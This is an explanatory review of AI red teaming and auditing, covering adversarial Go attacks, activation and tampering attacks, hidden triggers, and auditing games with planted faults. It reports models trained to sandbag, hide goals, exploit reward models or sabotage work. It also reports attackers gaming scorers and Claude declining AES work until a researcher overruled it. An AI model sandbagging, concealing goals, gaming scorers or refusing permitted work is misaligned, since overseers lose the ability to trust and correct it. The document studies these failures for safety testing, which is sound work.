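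The clearest case of a machine finding a new and understandable weakness comes from the board game Go. By 2022 the best Go programs could beat top professionals. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes attacking programs trained to beat these Go programs. The attackers learned to slowly surround a ring of the strong program's stones, which the program would fail to defend until it was too late.

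People could then use the trick themselves. A Go expert who co-wrote the paper beat the leading programs KataGo and Leela Zero while they searched 100,000 positions before each move. The expert also won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on a public Go server, and even beat it after giving it a nine-stone head start. So the difficult part was finding the weakness, since a person who could not normally have beaten these programs could understand and exploit it.

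The weakness was also difficult to fix. KataGo's developer trained the program on examples of the attack, but *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes a retrained attacker that won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version. The developer added more examples, but another variation on the ring attack beat the May 2024 version. The paper also reports a quite different weakness, in which the program gives away two stones for nothing. A red team that tested KataGo only with the original ring attack could have found no failures in a program that was still easy to beat.

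In July 2026, an automated search found a weakness that experts had missed in HAWK, a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers can't forge. HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview found a much better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. For one small version, the expected work to recover a key fell from about 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of 67 million, though the larger versions remained impractical to break. *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (Wetmore, 2026) notes that HAWK's designers withdrew it.

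People had partly anticipated the weakness Claude found in HAWK. Mathematicians had already proved that a certain hidden symmetry would make an attack possible if anyone could find it, but they hadn't shown whether HAWK had one that could be found. Claude found one. The researcher working with Claude wasn't an expert in this branch of cryptography and mostly helped with project management, so the decisive idea probably didn't come from the researcher.

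Flaws in earlier candidates also emerged late in the review, and one candidate could be broken in an hour on a laptop. A late break therefore doesn't by itself show that machines can find flaws people can't. Both cases are also successes that researchers chose to publish, so they don't show how often such searches find nothing. They do show that when experts have found nothing after years of looking, this can be weak evidence that a different kind of searcher will find nothing.

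This is harder to repeat with language models. The final count shows whether a Go program has lost, and a key either works or doesn't, so a search can run for days without anyone judging the results. Many of the failures that worry developers, such as usable help with a weapon, have no such test.

### Failures that people struggle to understand

Anthropic's second result came closer to the limit of what its researchers could follow. Claude found an attack on AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, weakened from 10 rounds of scrambling to 7. The attack was 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one but still far too slow to use. Claude developed it in about a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. They aren't cryptographers, and specialists might have been quicker, but Anthropic says it has recently spent most of its time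 on this work checking Claude's results.

The HAWK attack was much easier to check because the researchers could run it and see whether it recovered the key. Nobody can run the attack on AES, so they had to follow the reasoning.

The hardest case is a failure whose harm people can't recognise, such as a subtly wrong safety analysis or a plan with a hidden purpose. Published examples are bound to be scarce, because somebody has to recognise a failure before they can report it, so their scarcity is very weak evidence of how common such failures are. An automated scorer might flag one, but reviewers who saw nothing wrong would probably dismiss it as a scoring error.

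### What people still decide

Automated attackers search for ways to reach a goal that people usually supply. GPT-Red's goals include leaking private data, running untrusted code and deleting files. Feffer and colleagues classified automated methods using, as one of the main features, how each method gets guidance on which harms to look for. If GPT-Red found an unlisted kind of failure while trying to steal a password, it would get no reward for it, and training would steer it back towards stealing passwords.

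Nasr and colleagues' attackers had similar help. In the reinforcement learning attacks, the attacker received the section of each paper that explained how the defence worked. Against a defence called MELON, the search succeeded 76% of the time without this information and 95% of the time with it.

Even Claude's work on AES needed a researcher's intervention. Claude at first declined to look for a better attack because so many people had already studied the cipher. The researcher told it to keep going, and later stopped it from switching to an easier target. Claude had wrongly assumed that experts would have found anything worth finding, and a human tester might make the same assumption.

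Scoring rules also affect what a search finds. In one of OpenAI's training tasks, the target was told never to use emojis, symbols or pictograms. An attacking model asked it to reply in Chinese, and the automatic check counted the Chinese characters as a violation. OpenAI says its attackers often exploit ambiguous cases like this. In work by Nasr and colleagues, an attacker learned to repeat a phrase many times because this made the target more likely to echo it. That raised the score without showing anything about the defence. Nobody had thought of these tricks in advance, but they mainly reveal flaws in the test.

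The Go attackers needed much less guidance, since any way of winning counted. Developers could try something similar with language models by rewarding an attacker for eliciting any behaviour that a judge rates as seriously bad. The search would no longer be limited to a list of harms, but its results would depend even more on what the judge can recognise.

### Blind spots that models share

Using several AI models as attackers and judges helps most if they make different mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far they do. Their starting point is a simple formula for two models that answer the same questions:

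k = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Agreement here means that both models are right or both are wrong. Suppose each is right 90% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, they would agree on 82% of questions and both be wrong on 1%. If they actually agree on 91%, k is 0.5, and both are wrong on 5.5%. With the same k, two AI testers that each miss 10% of failures would both miss 5.5% of them instead of 1%.

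The researchers' own measure refines this. It uses the probabilities that models assign to each answer and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. They applied it to 130 models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped.

The researchers also asked nine models to judge the answers of 39 others, and every judge favored models that resembled it. For example, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model's answers to be right 71% of the time and a large Llama model's 67% of the time, although the small Qwen model had scored lower on the multiple-choice version of the questions (41%, against 51% for the Llama model). The bias remained after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy.

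Goel and colleagues used exam questions and models that are now old, and they didn't test whether models overlook the same attacks or the same harmful replies. Similarity might even help an attacker, since a model that shares a target's weaknesses may be better at finding attacks that fool it. Models from different developers also seem to share weaknesses. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran, the 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the toughest target, worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time.

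The danger is greater when models act as judges. GPT-Red started from the weights of GPT-5.5, and if a closely related model also graded the results, all three models might classify the same harmful reply as harmless. Choosing a judge from another developer should help, but perhaps not much, because Goel and colleagues measured the overlap between models from different developers.

A weaker tester can be useful if its mistakes differ from a stronger model's. In another of their experiments, small models labelled the training data for larger ones, and the larger models generally improved most on tasks where the small and large models had initially made different mistakes. People may now be worse than GPT-Red at writing prompt injections, but they could still notice harmful replies that similar models would all miss.

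## Attacking internal activations in place of inputs nobody can imagine

Every attack described so far produces an actual input, but some failures have triggers that neither people nor programs can write. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) gives an extreme example, credited to Paul Christiano, of a model that behaves well unless its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a huge number from a public factoring challenge. Even testers who understood this model perfectly couldn't make it fail without factoring the number. If somebody publishes the factors later, the model may receive them during use and misbehave.

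The same problem arises with any trigger that is easier to recognise than to produce. Another of Hubinger's examples is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics. When he wrote, nobody knew whether such a proof existed, so testers could not write that input or show that it was possible.

One response is to make the attacker's job easier. A relaxed adversary is an attacker that can describe a kind of input or change the model's internal activations directly, so it doesn't have to produce an actual input.

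### Describing an input instead of writing it

In Christiano's proposal, the attacker describes a kind of input, such as "text that contains the factors of RSA-2048", and an overseer judges whether the model would behave unacceptably on it. Honest mistakes count as acceptable because the aim is to rule out the worst behaviour, which a model can avoid without being good at its job.

The descriptions need some limit. If an attacker could submit "inputs that would make this model want to kill everyone", every model would fail, because the description already contains the failure. Christiano therefore requires that a good model be able to avoid failing on any allowed description without much trouble, and that the attacker be able to find a description that exposes a bad model.

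Hubinger replaces the fixed limit with probabilities. If α is a description and inputs come from real use, then

P(unacceptable) ≈ max over α of P(α) × P(unacceptable | α)

The attacker compares descriptions by multiplying the chance that an input fits the description by the chance that the model behaves unacceptably if it does. Suppose one input in 10,000 will contain a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and the overseer sees a 20% chance that the model misbehaves on such inputs. The product is one in 50,000. If half of all inputs will carry a date after 2030 and the model misbehaves on one in 100,000 of those, the product is one in 200,000, so the attacker submits the first description. Far-fetched descriptions have little effect because real inputs almost never fit them.

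The product is the chance that an input both fits the description and causes a failure, so it cannot exceed the total chance of failure. It equals the total only when the description covers every failure. A low product can therefore mean either that the model is safe or that the attacker missed the right description, as in ordinary red teaming.

The overseer must also estimate both probabilities without running the model on the input. Hubinger imagines a person who can consult the model itself, but that person would need a reason to trust its help. One of his answers is to use an earlier version of the model that people already trust. Even then, he concludes, the plan has little chance of working unless the overseer can look inside the model and understand what it finds.

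### Changing the activations directly

An attacker who can change a model's activations can bring out a failure without knowing what input triggers it. Suppose the model's early layers compute whether the input contains a trigger and store the answer in one activation, which is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. If the later layers produce bad behaviour whenever that activation is 1, the attacker only has to set it to 1. In a real model the answer is probably spread over many activations, so the attacker has to search for the right combination.

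Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, used this kind of search to train models. They credit posts by Christiano and Hubinger, along with Jermyn's *Latent Adversarial Training* (2022), for insights into the method. Its name comes from latent space, the space of a model's internal activations. Training solves

min over θ of Σᵢ max over δᵢ of L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ), with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε

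Here f is the part of the model up to a chosen layer, g is the rest, and θ stands for all the weights. For each training input xᵢ, the loss L measures how far the output is from the correct one, yᵢ. A program first keeps the weights fixed and looks for the change δᵢ to the activations that raises the loss most within the size limit ε. It then keeps that change in place and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. A red team that only wants to test a model needs only the first step.

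Casper and colleagues hoped that a model trained to resist changes to its activations would also resist inputs that nobody had tried. They weren't trying to stop attackers who can reach the activations themselves. To check whether the resistance carried over, they planted trojans (hidden rules that make a model misbehave when the input contains a trigger), trained the models further on clean data, and measured how much of the trojan behavior remained. They compared latent training with training against changes to the input. For text, they made the input changes to the embeddings, the numbers that represent each word as it enters the model.

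| Task and model | Attacks or harmful text left out of training | Planted trojans |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying images (ResNet-50) | Latent training gained 68% more | 68% more for triggers pasted onto images, 1.5% more for natural features |
| Spotting descriptions of injuries (DeBERTa) | 1.1% more | 1.0% more |
| Writing text, with Anthropic's data (Llama 2 7B) | About the same | Latent training better |
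| Writing text, with BeaverTails data (Llama 2 7B) | Latent training better | Embedding training better |

The percentages compare how much each method improved the trade-off between robustness and ordinary performance. Latent training did much better on two of the three image tests but only barely better on the third, spotting injuries. The two text-generation experiments used the same trojans and got opposite results, so the choice of data can matter more than the choice of method. Casper and colleagues didn't test jailbreaks, and their largest model had 7 billion parameters, so their results are only weak evidence about today's language models.

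Some of the training made models worse. Training the image model against small changes to pixels left it more vulnerable to other kinds of attack in most runs. In the text-writing experiments, some settings of latent training, embedding training and even training with random changes entrenched the trojans. A developer could therefore make a model more robust to every attack in a test while strengthening a fault that the test doesn't cover.

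### Steering towards a particular harm

Casper and colleagues' attacker only tries to make the output wrong. Sheshadri and colleagues introduced a targeted version in 2024, in which the attacker pushes the model towards a particular harmful answer. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) gives the objective, where y is a harmless answer and ỹ is a harmful one:

min over θ of max over δ of L(g(f(x) + δ), y) − L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ)

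The attacker makes the harmless answer less likely and the harmful one more likely, and training then does the reverse. In that paper's version, the attacker may change the activations at the embeddings and at layers 8, 16 and 24 by a distance of up to 6.0, and takes 16 steps to find each change.

A targeted attack is more relevant to jailbreaks, but somebody has to write the harmful answer first. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* that this limits training to the same few behaviours, while real jailbreaks produce many kinds of harmful reply, such as role play, code and text in other languages. Their attacker needs no target answer. It searches for several changes at an early layer that each cause a large shift at a later layer, and it scores the set by its nuclear norm, which is higher when the shifts point in different directions. For example,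 two shifts of length 1 score 1.41 if they are identical and 2 if they are at right angles.

Chen and colleagues tested this attacker on three open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. It elicited more varied harmful replies, and training against it made the models more resistant to jailbreaks. It searches more widely than a targeted attack, but it still starts from a list of harmful requests, so it could miss failures unrelated to them.

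Changing activations at random takes less compute than searching for harmful changes. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) trains models to give their original answers while random noise disturbs selected layers. This may help with ordinary fragility, but random noise is a poor way to find a rare fault. In a layer with 4,096 activations, only about 1/64 of a random change's length typically lies along any one chosen direction. An attacker who searches for the right direction can put the full length of the change into it. In Casper and colleagues' experiments, latent adversarial training usually worked better than training with random changes of the same size.

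### When a search of activations covers every real input

An internal attack can sometimes support a stronger conclusion than any number of input attacks. Let R be the set of all activations that real inputs can cause at the chosen layer, and let A be the set that the attacker may use. If A contains all of R, then

worst behaviour over R ≤ worst behaviour over A

In that case the test is conservative, meaning that if nothing in A makes the model misbehave, no real input can either, including inputs nobody has imagined. For a model that writes text, R must include the activations at every word position and those that arise as the model reads its own earlier output.

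In latent adversarial training, A contains all activations within a distance ε of those that known inputs cause, so the test is conservative only if every possible input causes activations in A. Inputs that nobody has thought of are the most likely to cause activations outside it.

A layer with just two activations, a and b, shows what can go wrong. Suppose real inputs can move a anywhere from −4 to 4 but always leave b at 0. The model misbehaves if a is at least 3 or b is at least 2, so only the first failure can happen in real use. The testers know one ordinary input, which produces the activations (0, 0), and they search a circle around that point.

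| Radius of the search | Reaches the real trigger (a ≥ 3) | Reaches the impossible failure (b ≥ 2) | What the testers conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | The model is safe, which is wrong |
| 2.5 | No | Yes | The model is unsafe, but for the wrong reason |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | The model is unsafe, with one real failure and one impossible one |

Only the largest circle contains everything that real inputs can cause. The middle circle may be the most dangerous in practice. If the developer searches within it and trains away the failure they find, the next search at that radius will find nothing, even though the real trigger still works.

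A long, thin rectangle around the line b = 0 would find the real trigger without raising the false alarm. But testers could draw it only if they knew which activations real inputs can cause, and nobody knows that for a layer with thousands of activations. Casper and colleagues roughly approximate this region by keeping each activation within the range it covers in the current batch of examples. In the two-dimensional case, these limits would hold b at 0 and remove the false alarm. But if a ranged only from −1 to 1 in that batch, the limits would also exclude the real trigger. An unusual input could well push activations outside their usual range, so the limits make the attack more realistic but less conservative.

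An attacker with the right set can still search it badly. For example, a search that follows the slope of the loss for 16 steps can stop at a mild failure and miss a severe one elsewhere in the set.

### Do tampering attacks bound the success of unseen inputs?

Since nobody can check the condition directly, researchers have tested whether internal attacks succeed at least as often as input attacks. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest such test. A tampering attack changes a model's activations or weights. The paper compares this to testing a building under more weight than it will ever have to carry.

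They took one model, Llama 3 8B, and used eight methods to make it forget biology that could help with weapons. They saved eight versions from each method and added one published model, for a total of 65. They then tried to recover the knowledge, which they measured with a multiple-choice test. Five attacks used inputs, including GCG and a handwritten prompt. The other six were tampering attacks:

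- changing the embeddings
- changing the activations at layer 5
- removing 15% of the weights
- fine-tuning (further training) on harmless encyclopedia text
- two kinds of fine-tuning on biology papers

None of the 65 models had trained against the input attacks, so these could stand in for attacks that a developer hadn't foreseen.

The better of the two kinds of biology fine-tuning matched or beat the best input attack on 64 of the 65 models. As a harder test, staff at the UK AI Security Institute used an attack that the rest of the team couldn't see. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. The next table shows test scores for the best version from some of the methods, and how well that version could still hold a conversation.

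| Method of forgetting | Before attack | After best input attack | After best tampering attack | Conversation score (out of 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 0.71 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

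Guessing would score about 25%. A red team with only the five input attacks would have concluded that representation rerouting removed nearly all the knowledge, when most of it was still there. The models probably didn't just relearn the biology from the papers. A single training step on 64 passages of harmless biology raised the score by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods.

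This supports using fine-tuning as a cautious estimate of what a model knows. The approach should also work in principle, because once fine-tuning has restored nearly everything the original model knew, an input attack has little left to recover. But the estimate can be far higher than what users will get from the model. Tampering raised the representation rerouting model's score to 66%, while no input attack in the study raised it above 28%. The tampering result doesn't show that a prompt could ever reach 66%.

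The count of 64 out of 65 is weaker evidence than it sounds. All the models came from the same original, and most were successive versions from the same eight training runs, so they are much closer to nine independent cases than to 65. Each input attack also had to work on every question, while a real attacker could tailor an attack to each question. The unmodified model broke the pattern, since the best input attack raised its score slightly more than any tampering did.

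The evidence is weaker still for attacks on activations. Che and colleagues found that the success of these attacks correlated with that of the five input attacks, which could help to rank models by vulnerability. The correlations with the institute's private attack were weaker, and only removing weights and fine-tuning on harmless text remained clearly related to its success. Tampering results for one biology test also did little to predict performance on a different biology test from the institute once ordinary scores were taken into account. A developer therefore can't assume that attacks on activations set an upper limit on what inputs can do, or that a result for one kind of knowledge holds for another.

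In a smaller experiment, Che and colleagues attacked nine versions of the same model, eight of which had been trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning again tended to beat the input attacks, and the success of tampering correlated well with the success of Cascade, a private attack carried out over several messages. Nine models were too few to show a reliable correlation with the ordinary input attacks.

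Tampering also took little compute. The attack on activations ran the model forward 600 times to get outputs and backward 600 times to work out how to improve the attack. GCG needed between 5,120 and 25,600 forward runs, and fine-tuning usually needed 16 or fewer in each direction. Developers already have the weights, so the compute required is a poor reason to skip these tests. *TamperBench* (2026) collects many such attacks in one toolkit and measures a model's general ability and its compliance with harmful requests after each one.

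### Choosing where to attack

The result of an attack can depend on which layer the attacker changes. To expose the RSA-2048 model, the attacker has to intervene after the model has checked whether the factors are present. At an earlier layer, the attacker would need activations that represent the factors, which are as hard to find as the factors themselves. At the last layer, the attacker can produce almost any output directly, so every model would seem unsafe. The useful layers are somewhere in between and may differ from one fault to another.

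Casper and colleagues tried several layers and kept those that gave the best results on ordinary and adversarial tests. For language models, these were early layers, such as layer 4 of 32. This is a reasonable way to choose layers for training, but it judges them only on failures the researchers can already measure. They also report that the size limit ε is hard to interpret and that they had no principled way to set it. A red team could attack at several layers and size limits and report all the results, so readers can see how much the conclusion depends on each choice.

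### Recognising a failure and tracing it to an input

Testers who attack internal activations don't have to imagine the input that would cause a failure, but they still have to recognise the failure. A targeted attack tries to make the model produce a harmful answer that someone has already written. An untargeted attack looks for any departure from the expected answer, and its loss doesn't distinguish dangerous departures from harmless ones. Large changes to the activations can also break the model so badly that it produces nonsense, which an automatic judge may misclassify.

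When a judge finds a failure, the developer may object that no real input could have caused it. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that a model has many internal states that no input can produce. Testers can try to answer the objection by searching for an input that produces similar activations. If they find one, they have an ordinary failure that anyone can reproduce. If they don't, the state may be unreachable, or their search may have been too weak. They attacked the activations because of this same uncertainty.

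### When training hides the fault

A developer learns little when a model withstands the same internal attack it was trained against. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 2 7B models with a different attack from the one used in training. The researchers compared each model's activations on harmful and harmless requests to find a "refusal direction", then removed that direction from every layer and sent the model 520 harmful requests.

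The attack on each model used that model's own refusal direction. The original model refused 20.4% of the requests, a model with embedding training refused 38.1%, and one with latent training refused 16.9%. The difference between the original and latent-trained models could be due to chance, but latent training clearly did worse than embedding training. Latent training seems to have concentrated refusal in fewer directions, which may have made refusal easier to remove. Two directions accounted for about 74% of the difference between harmful and harmless requests in the latent-trained model, compared with about 54% in the original.

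Latent training helped somewhat against refusal directions taken from the other models. An outside tester who borrowed an attack from a similar model could therefore have reported an improvement and missed a weakness that an attack built from the model's own activations would have revealed. Developers can reduce this problem by keeping some kinds of internal attack out of training and using them only for tests. They can also plant a fault in a copy of the model and check whether the attack still reveals it after training.

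### How much an internal attack adds to a clean result

If a developer wants to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, failing to recover it by fine-tuning is much stronger evidence than failing to elicit it with prompts, because fine-tuning lets the attacker change the model itself. The model also has to remain useful. TAR resisted tampering best in Che and colleagues' tests, scoring 36% afterward, but its conversation score of 0.12 suggests that it had lost much more than its knowledge of dangerous biology. None of the eight methods produced a model that both scored low after tampering and worked well.

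A developer may claim that its safeguards will stop outside users from drawing harmful behaviour out of a model. If the model fails an internal attack, that is a warning, but it needn't rule out release, because users of a closed model can't change its activations. The failure suggests that the safeguards suppress the harmful behaviour without removing it, so the developer has reason to search harder for an input that brings it out. If the developer plans to publish the weights, or thieves might steal them, attackers could realistically tamper with the model, and the failure counts directly against the claim.

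Internal attacks could add the most support to a claim that the model has no harmful tendencies of its own, because they may set off behavior whose trigger no tester could write. But their results are also hardest to interpret for this claim, because fine-tuning on harmful examples can create a new tendency, and a large enough change to the activations can make a harmless model do almost anything. Small changes avoid this problem but may miss the trigger. If fairly large changes at several layers produced no harmful behavior, that would still be useful evidence against simple hidden triggers. Testers would also still need input attacks, which use only inputs the model could really receive and sometimes succeed where internal attacks fail.

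## Using planted faults to measure what the testers catch

When testers find no fault of a given kind, that is stronger evidence that the model has none if they usually find such faults. To measure how often they do, researchers train a fault into a model, give the model to testers who don't know what the fault is, and record whether they find it. This exercise is called an auditing game. The model is a positive control, like the sample of known poison that a chemist uses to check that a test detects poison.

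The share of planted faults that testers find estimates their elicitation rate for unsafe models, which is the chance that their procedure brings out a failure. They also need to measure how often they flag acceptable models, because testers who flagged every model would never miss a fault. They use both rates to calculate how much a clean result should count.

### Setting up the game

Whoever plants a fault has to show that it is there. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) describe a UK AI Security Institute game about sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability. They trained some models to do badly unless the input contained a password. Each of these models had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password on at least one task, which showed that it still had the ability.

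The fault also shouldn't be too easy to find. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) found in *AuditBench* that models with planted behaviours often disclosed them when asked, so the researchers trained the models further not to disclose them.

Testers should have the same access and time in the planted-fault game as in the real test. If the real test gives them a chat window for a week, a game in which they study the weights for a month will probably overestimate what they catch.

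Human testers are hard to find because few people have the skills, and nobody can play the same game twice, since they know the answer afterwards. The number of faults matters as well as the number of teams. If ten teams look for the same fault and seven find it, that is weak evidence about any other fault. Human teams can also share blind spots, as AI models do, and then a second team adds little.

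Taylor and colleagues gave two of their fault-free models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, so that testers couldn't win just by noticing that someone had altered a model.

### Four human teams and one hidden goal

In March 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which describes a game in which four human teams audited a language model. The model had learned to exploit flaws in reward models, which score answers during training, by giving answers they would wrongly rate highly. It had also been trained to conceal this goal.

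Three teams could study the model's weights and training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it failed. That fits the idea that deeper access helps, but only one team lacked that access, so the difference could also be due to skill or luck. The game included no fault-free models, so it couldn't measure how often the successful teams would have reported a fault where there was none.

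### A team that suspected the wrong models

Taylor and colleagues' main game had two sandbagging models and three benign ones. A team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to examine the models without training them, then another 80 in which the team could also train them. To win, the team had to put the chance of sandbagging at 90% or more for both sandbagging models and at 50% or less for each benign one, and give clear evidence for its accusations.

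| Model | What it was | Team's estimate without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on one set of hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign copy of a small Llama model, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

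After the first phase, the team was confident that Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy, but Cedar had learned to imitate a weaker model's answers so closely that its mistakes looked genuine. The team was right about Oak, but partly for the wrong reason, because it was most suspicious of Oak's results on a set of reasoning puzzles, where Oak was performing as well as it could. Yew was a copy of the model that the team had been given as a trustworthy comparison, and the rules forbade the team from investigating where a model came from.

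Training helped with Cedar. A single correct demonstration of a task was enough to restore a sandbagging model's full performance on it. But the same training sometimes improved benign models too, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. The team ran out of time before it could train any model on the hacking tasks or train Yew at all. Later analysis suggested that this training would probably have exposed Oak and cleared Yew, so the score depended partly on the deadline.

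In each phase the team caught one of the two sandbaggers. It wrongly accused all three benign models in the first phase and two of them in the second. An accusation from this team was therefore not evidence that a model was sandbagging. However, Taylor and colleagues caution that one team and ten models, including five from a practice game, are too few to estimate detection rates.

### AI agents as testers

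An AI agent can play the same game many times, because each run starts with no memory of the last. In July 2025, Anthropic described three such agents in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. Their success rates measure different things:

- An investigator, which had to discover the goal in the four-team game, succeeded in 13% of runs. Running many copies and pooling their findings raised this to 42%.
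- An evaluation agent, which people told what behaviour to look for, built a test that separated models with the behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs.
- A red-teaming agent, which held hundreds of conversations in parallel, brought out 7 of 10 planted behaviours.

The 88% comes from tests in which someone had already named the fault, so it doesn't measure how often unknown faults would be found. The red-teaming agent had to search without being told the fault, but a person then had to read the many suspicious conversations it produced. Those conversations showed 7 out of 10 faults, some of which a tired reader could still miss. The investigator's results may be too high, because Anthropic also used the four-team game while developing the agent. Single runs often stuck to an early guess, which is one reason pooling helped.

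*AuditBench* is a much larger set of 56 models, all based on Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery, a hidden preference for Russia's interests, or cheating on programming tests. The researchers planted each behaviour in four ways, training the model on either example conversations or invented documents describing the behaviour, then using one of two methods to stop it confessing. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that newer ones have since overtaken. It could make ten guesses about each target, and one correct guess counted as a success.

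With ordinary chat access, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had another model write many openings for the target to continue as plain text, raised this to 58.0%. Success depended heavily on how the fault had been planted. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

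Some tools made the agent worse. One altered the target's activations to make it more honest, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3%. The altered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. In other runs the agent had the evidence but misread it. One model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and the agent mistook this for sycophancy even after reading summaries that described the change. *AuditBench* has no fault-free models and doesn't penalise wrong guesses, so these figures also don't measure false alarms.

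### People working with agents

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a January 2026 game at Anthropic in which a person and an agent together did better than the agent alone. The team trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage the company's work, such as by deleting data or breaking code. An automated red-teaming agent held about 2,100 conversations with these three models and two benign ones. A researcher who does this job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to read the results, and classified all five models correctly.

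The agent's own summary and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had recorded clear sabotage by the other two, and had usually flagged it in its notes on individual conversations. But those examples were hard to see once it averaged over thousands of conversations, many of which contained milder misbehaviour. The researcher found them by reading the conversations with the worst scores.

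The choice of benign models affected this result. Both misbehaved more than Anthropic's released version of Sonnet 4.5. If the agent had compared the saboteurs with that version, its scores alone would have been enough to identify all three. The saboteurs were also fairly easy to catch in one respect, because nobody had trained them to hide what they were doing.

The benefit of AI help varies a lot between people. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), 71 people tried to make models fail, with and without an AI assistant. Their average attack success rate rose from 4.0% to 14.2% with the assistant, but 35 of them never succeeded either way. The study planted no faults, so it can't show what share of a model's faults these people would catch.

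Human investigators could also use planted faults to check AI models that read records for them. METR, a research organisation, had about 1,300 transcripts to examine after a hack by a swarm of AI agents, and spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to help analyse the evidence. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes the investigators' doubts about whether those models reported accurately. Mixing in some transcripts with known misconduct would show how much of it the models miss.

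### From a count to a rate

A handful of planted faults gives only a rough elicitation rate. The usual exact method, named after the statisticians Clopper and Pearson, finds the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the count. If testers find x of n faults, the limits L and U of a 95% interval solve

P(x or more finds | true rate L) = 0.025

P(x or fewer finds | true rate U) = 0.025

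With seven of ten planted faults found, L is about 35% and U about 93%, so the red-teaming agent might miss anywhere from about 7% to 65% of similar faults. The table shows the results of the same method for the smaller games.

| Testers | Found | 95% interval | Benign models accused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four human teams, one fault | 3 of 4 | 19% to 99% | None included |
| Sandbagging team, either phase | 1 of 2 | 1% to 99% | 3 of 3, then 2 of 3 |
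| Anthropic's agent alone, January 2026 | 1 of 3 | 1% to 91% | Not reported |
| Researcher with that agent | 3 of 3 | 29% to 100% | 0 of 2 |

Even a team with the perfect score in the last row could still miss most saboteurs of the same kind. A team would have to find 36 out of 36 faults to bring the lower limit above 90%. The false-alarm rate is just as uncertain, since a team that accuses neither of two benign models could still have a true rate as high as 84%.

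Repeating the game narrows the interval only if the repeats are independent. The *AuditBench* agent made 16 attempts on each of 56 models, or 896 runs for each tool. Treating these as independent gives an interval of about 32% to 39% for ordinary chat access. But the runs covered only 14 behaviours, and some were far easier to find than others. The agent identified a model's excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17 of 64. If the rates for separate behaviours have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the interval for the average over similar behaviours is about 18% to 53%, and the rate for any one new fault could be almost anywhere from 0% to 100%.

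### Are natural faults harder to find?

These intervals account for chance, but not for how planted faults may differ from those a model develops by itself. Developers usually plant a fault with a short burst of training on one subject, which can leave traces that testers notice. One *AuditBench* model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely noticed this in ordinary chat. When a tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. With this tool, the agent found the fault in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. A bias that emerged gradually from huge, varied training data might leave no such clue.

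Planted faults can also be harder to find than natural ones, so the measured catch rate is not necessarily an upper bound on the rate for natural faults, and a low rate does not necessarily mean the testers are weak. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that planting a fault can damage a model's general abilities and make the fault harder to find. In 19 small models with harmless planted quirks, a technique that translates a model's intermediate activations into words tended to reveal more about the quirk in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). In another set of models, training to answer only yes or no had left some unable to explain their decisions, so testers couldn't learn anything by asking.

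Wang and colleagues suggest making planted models more realistic by blending the altered weights with the original ones:

new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × altered weights

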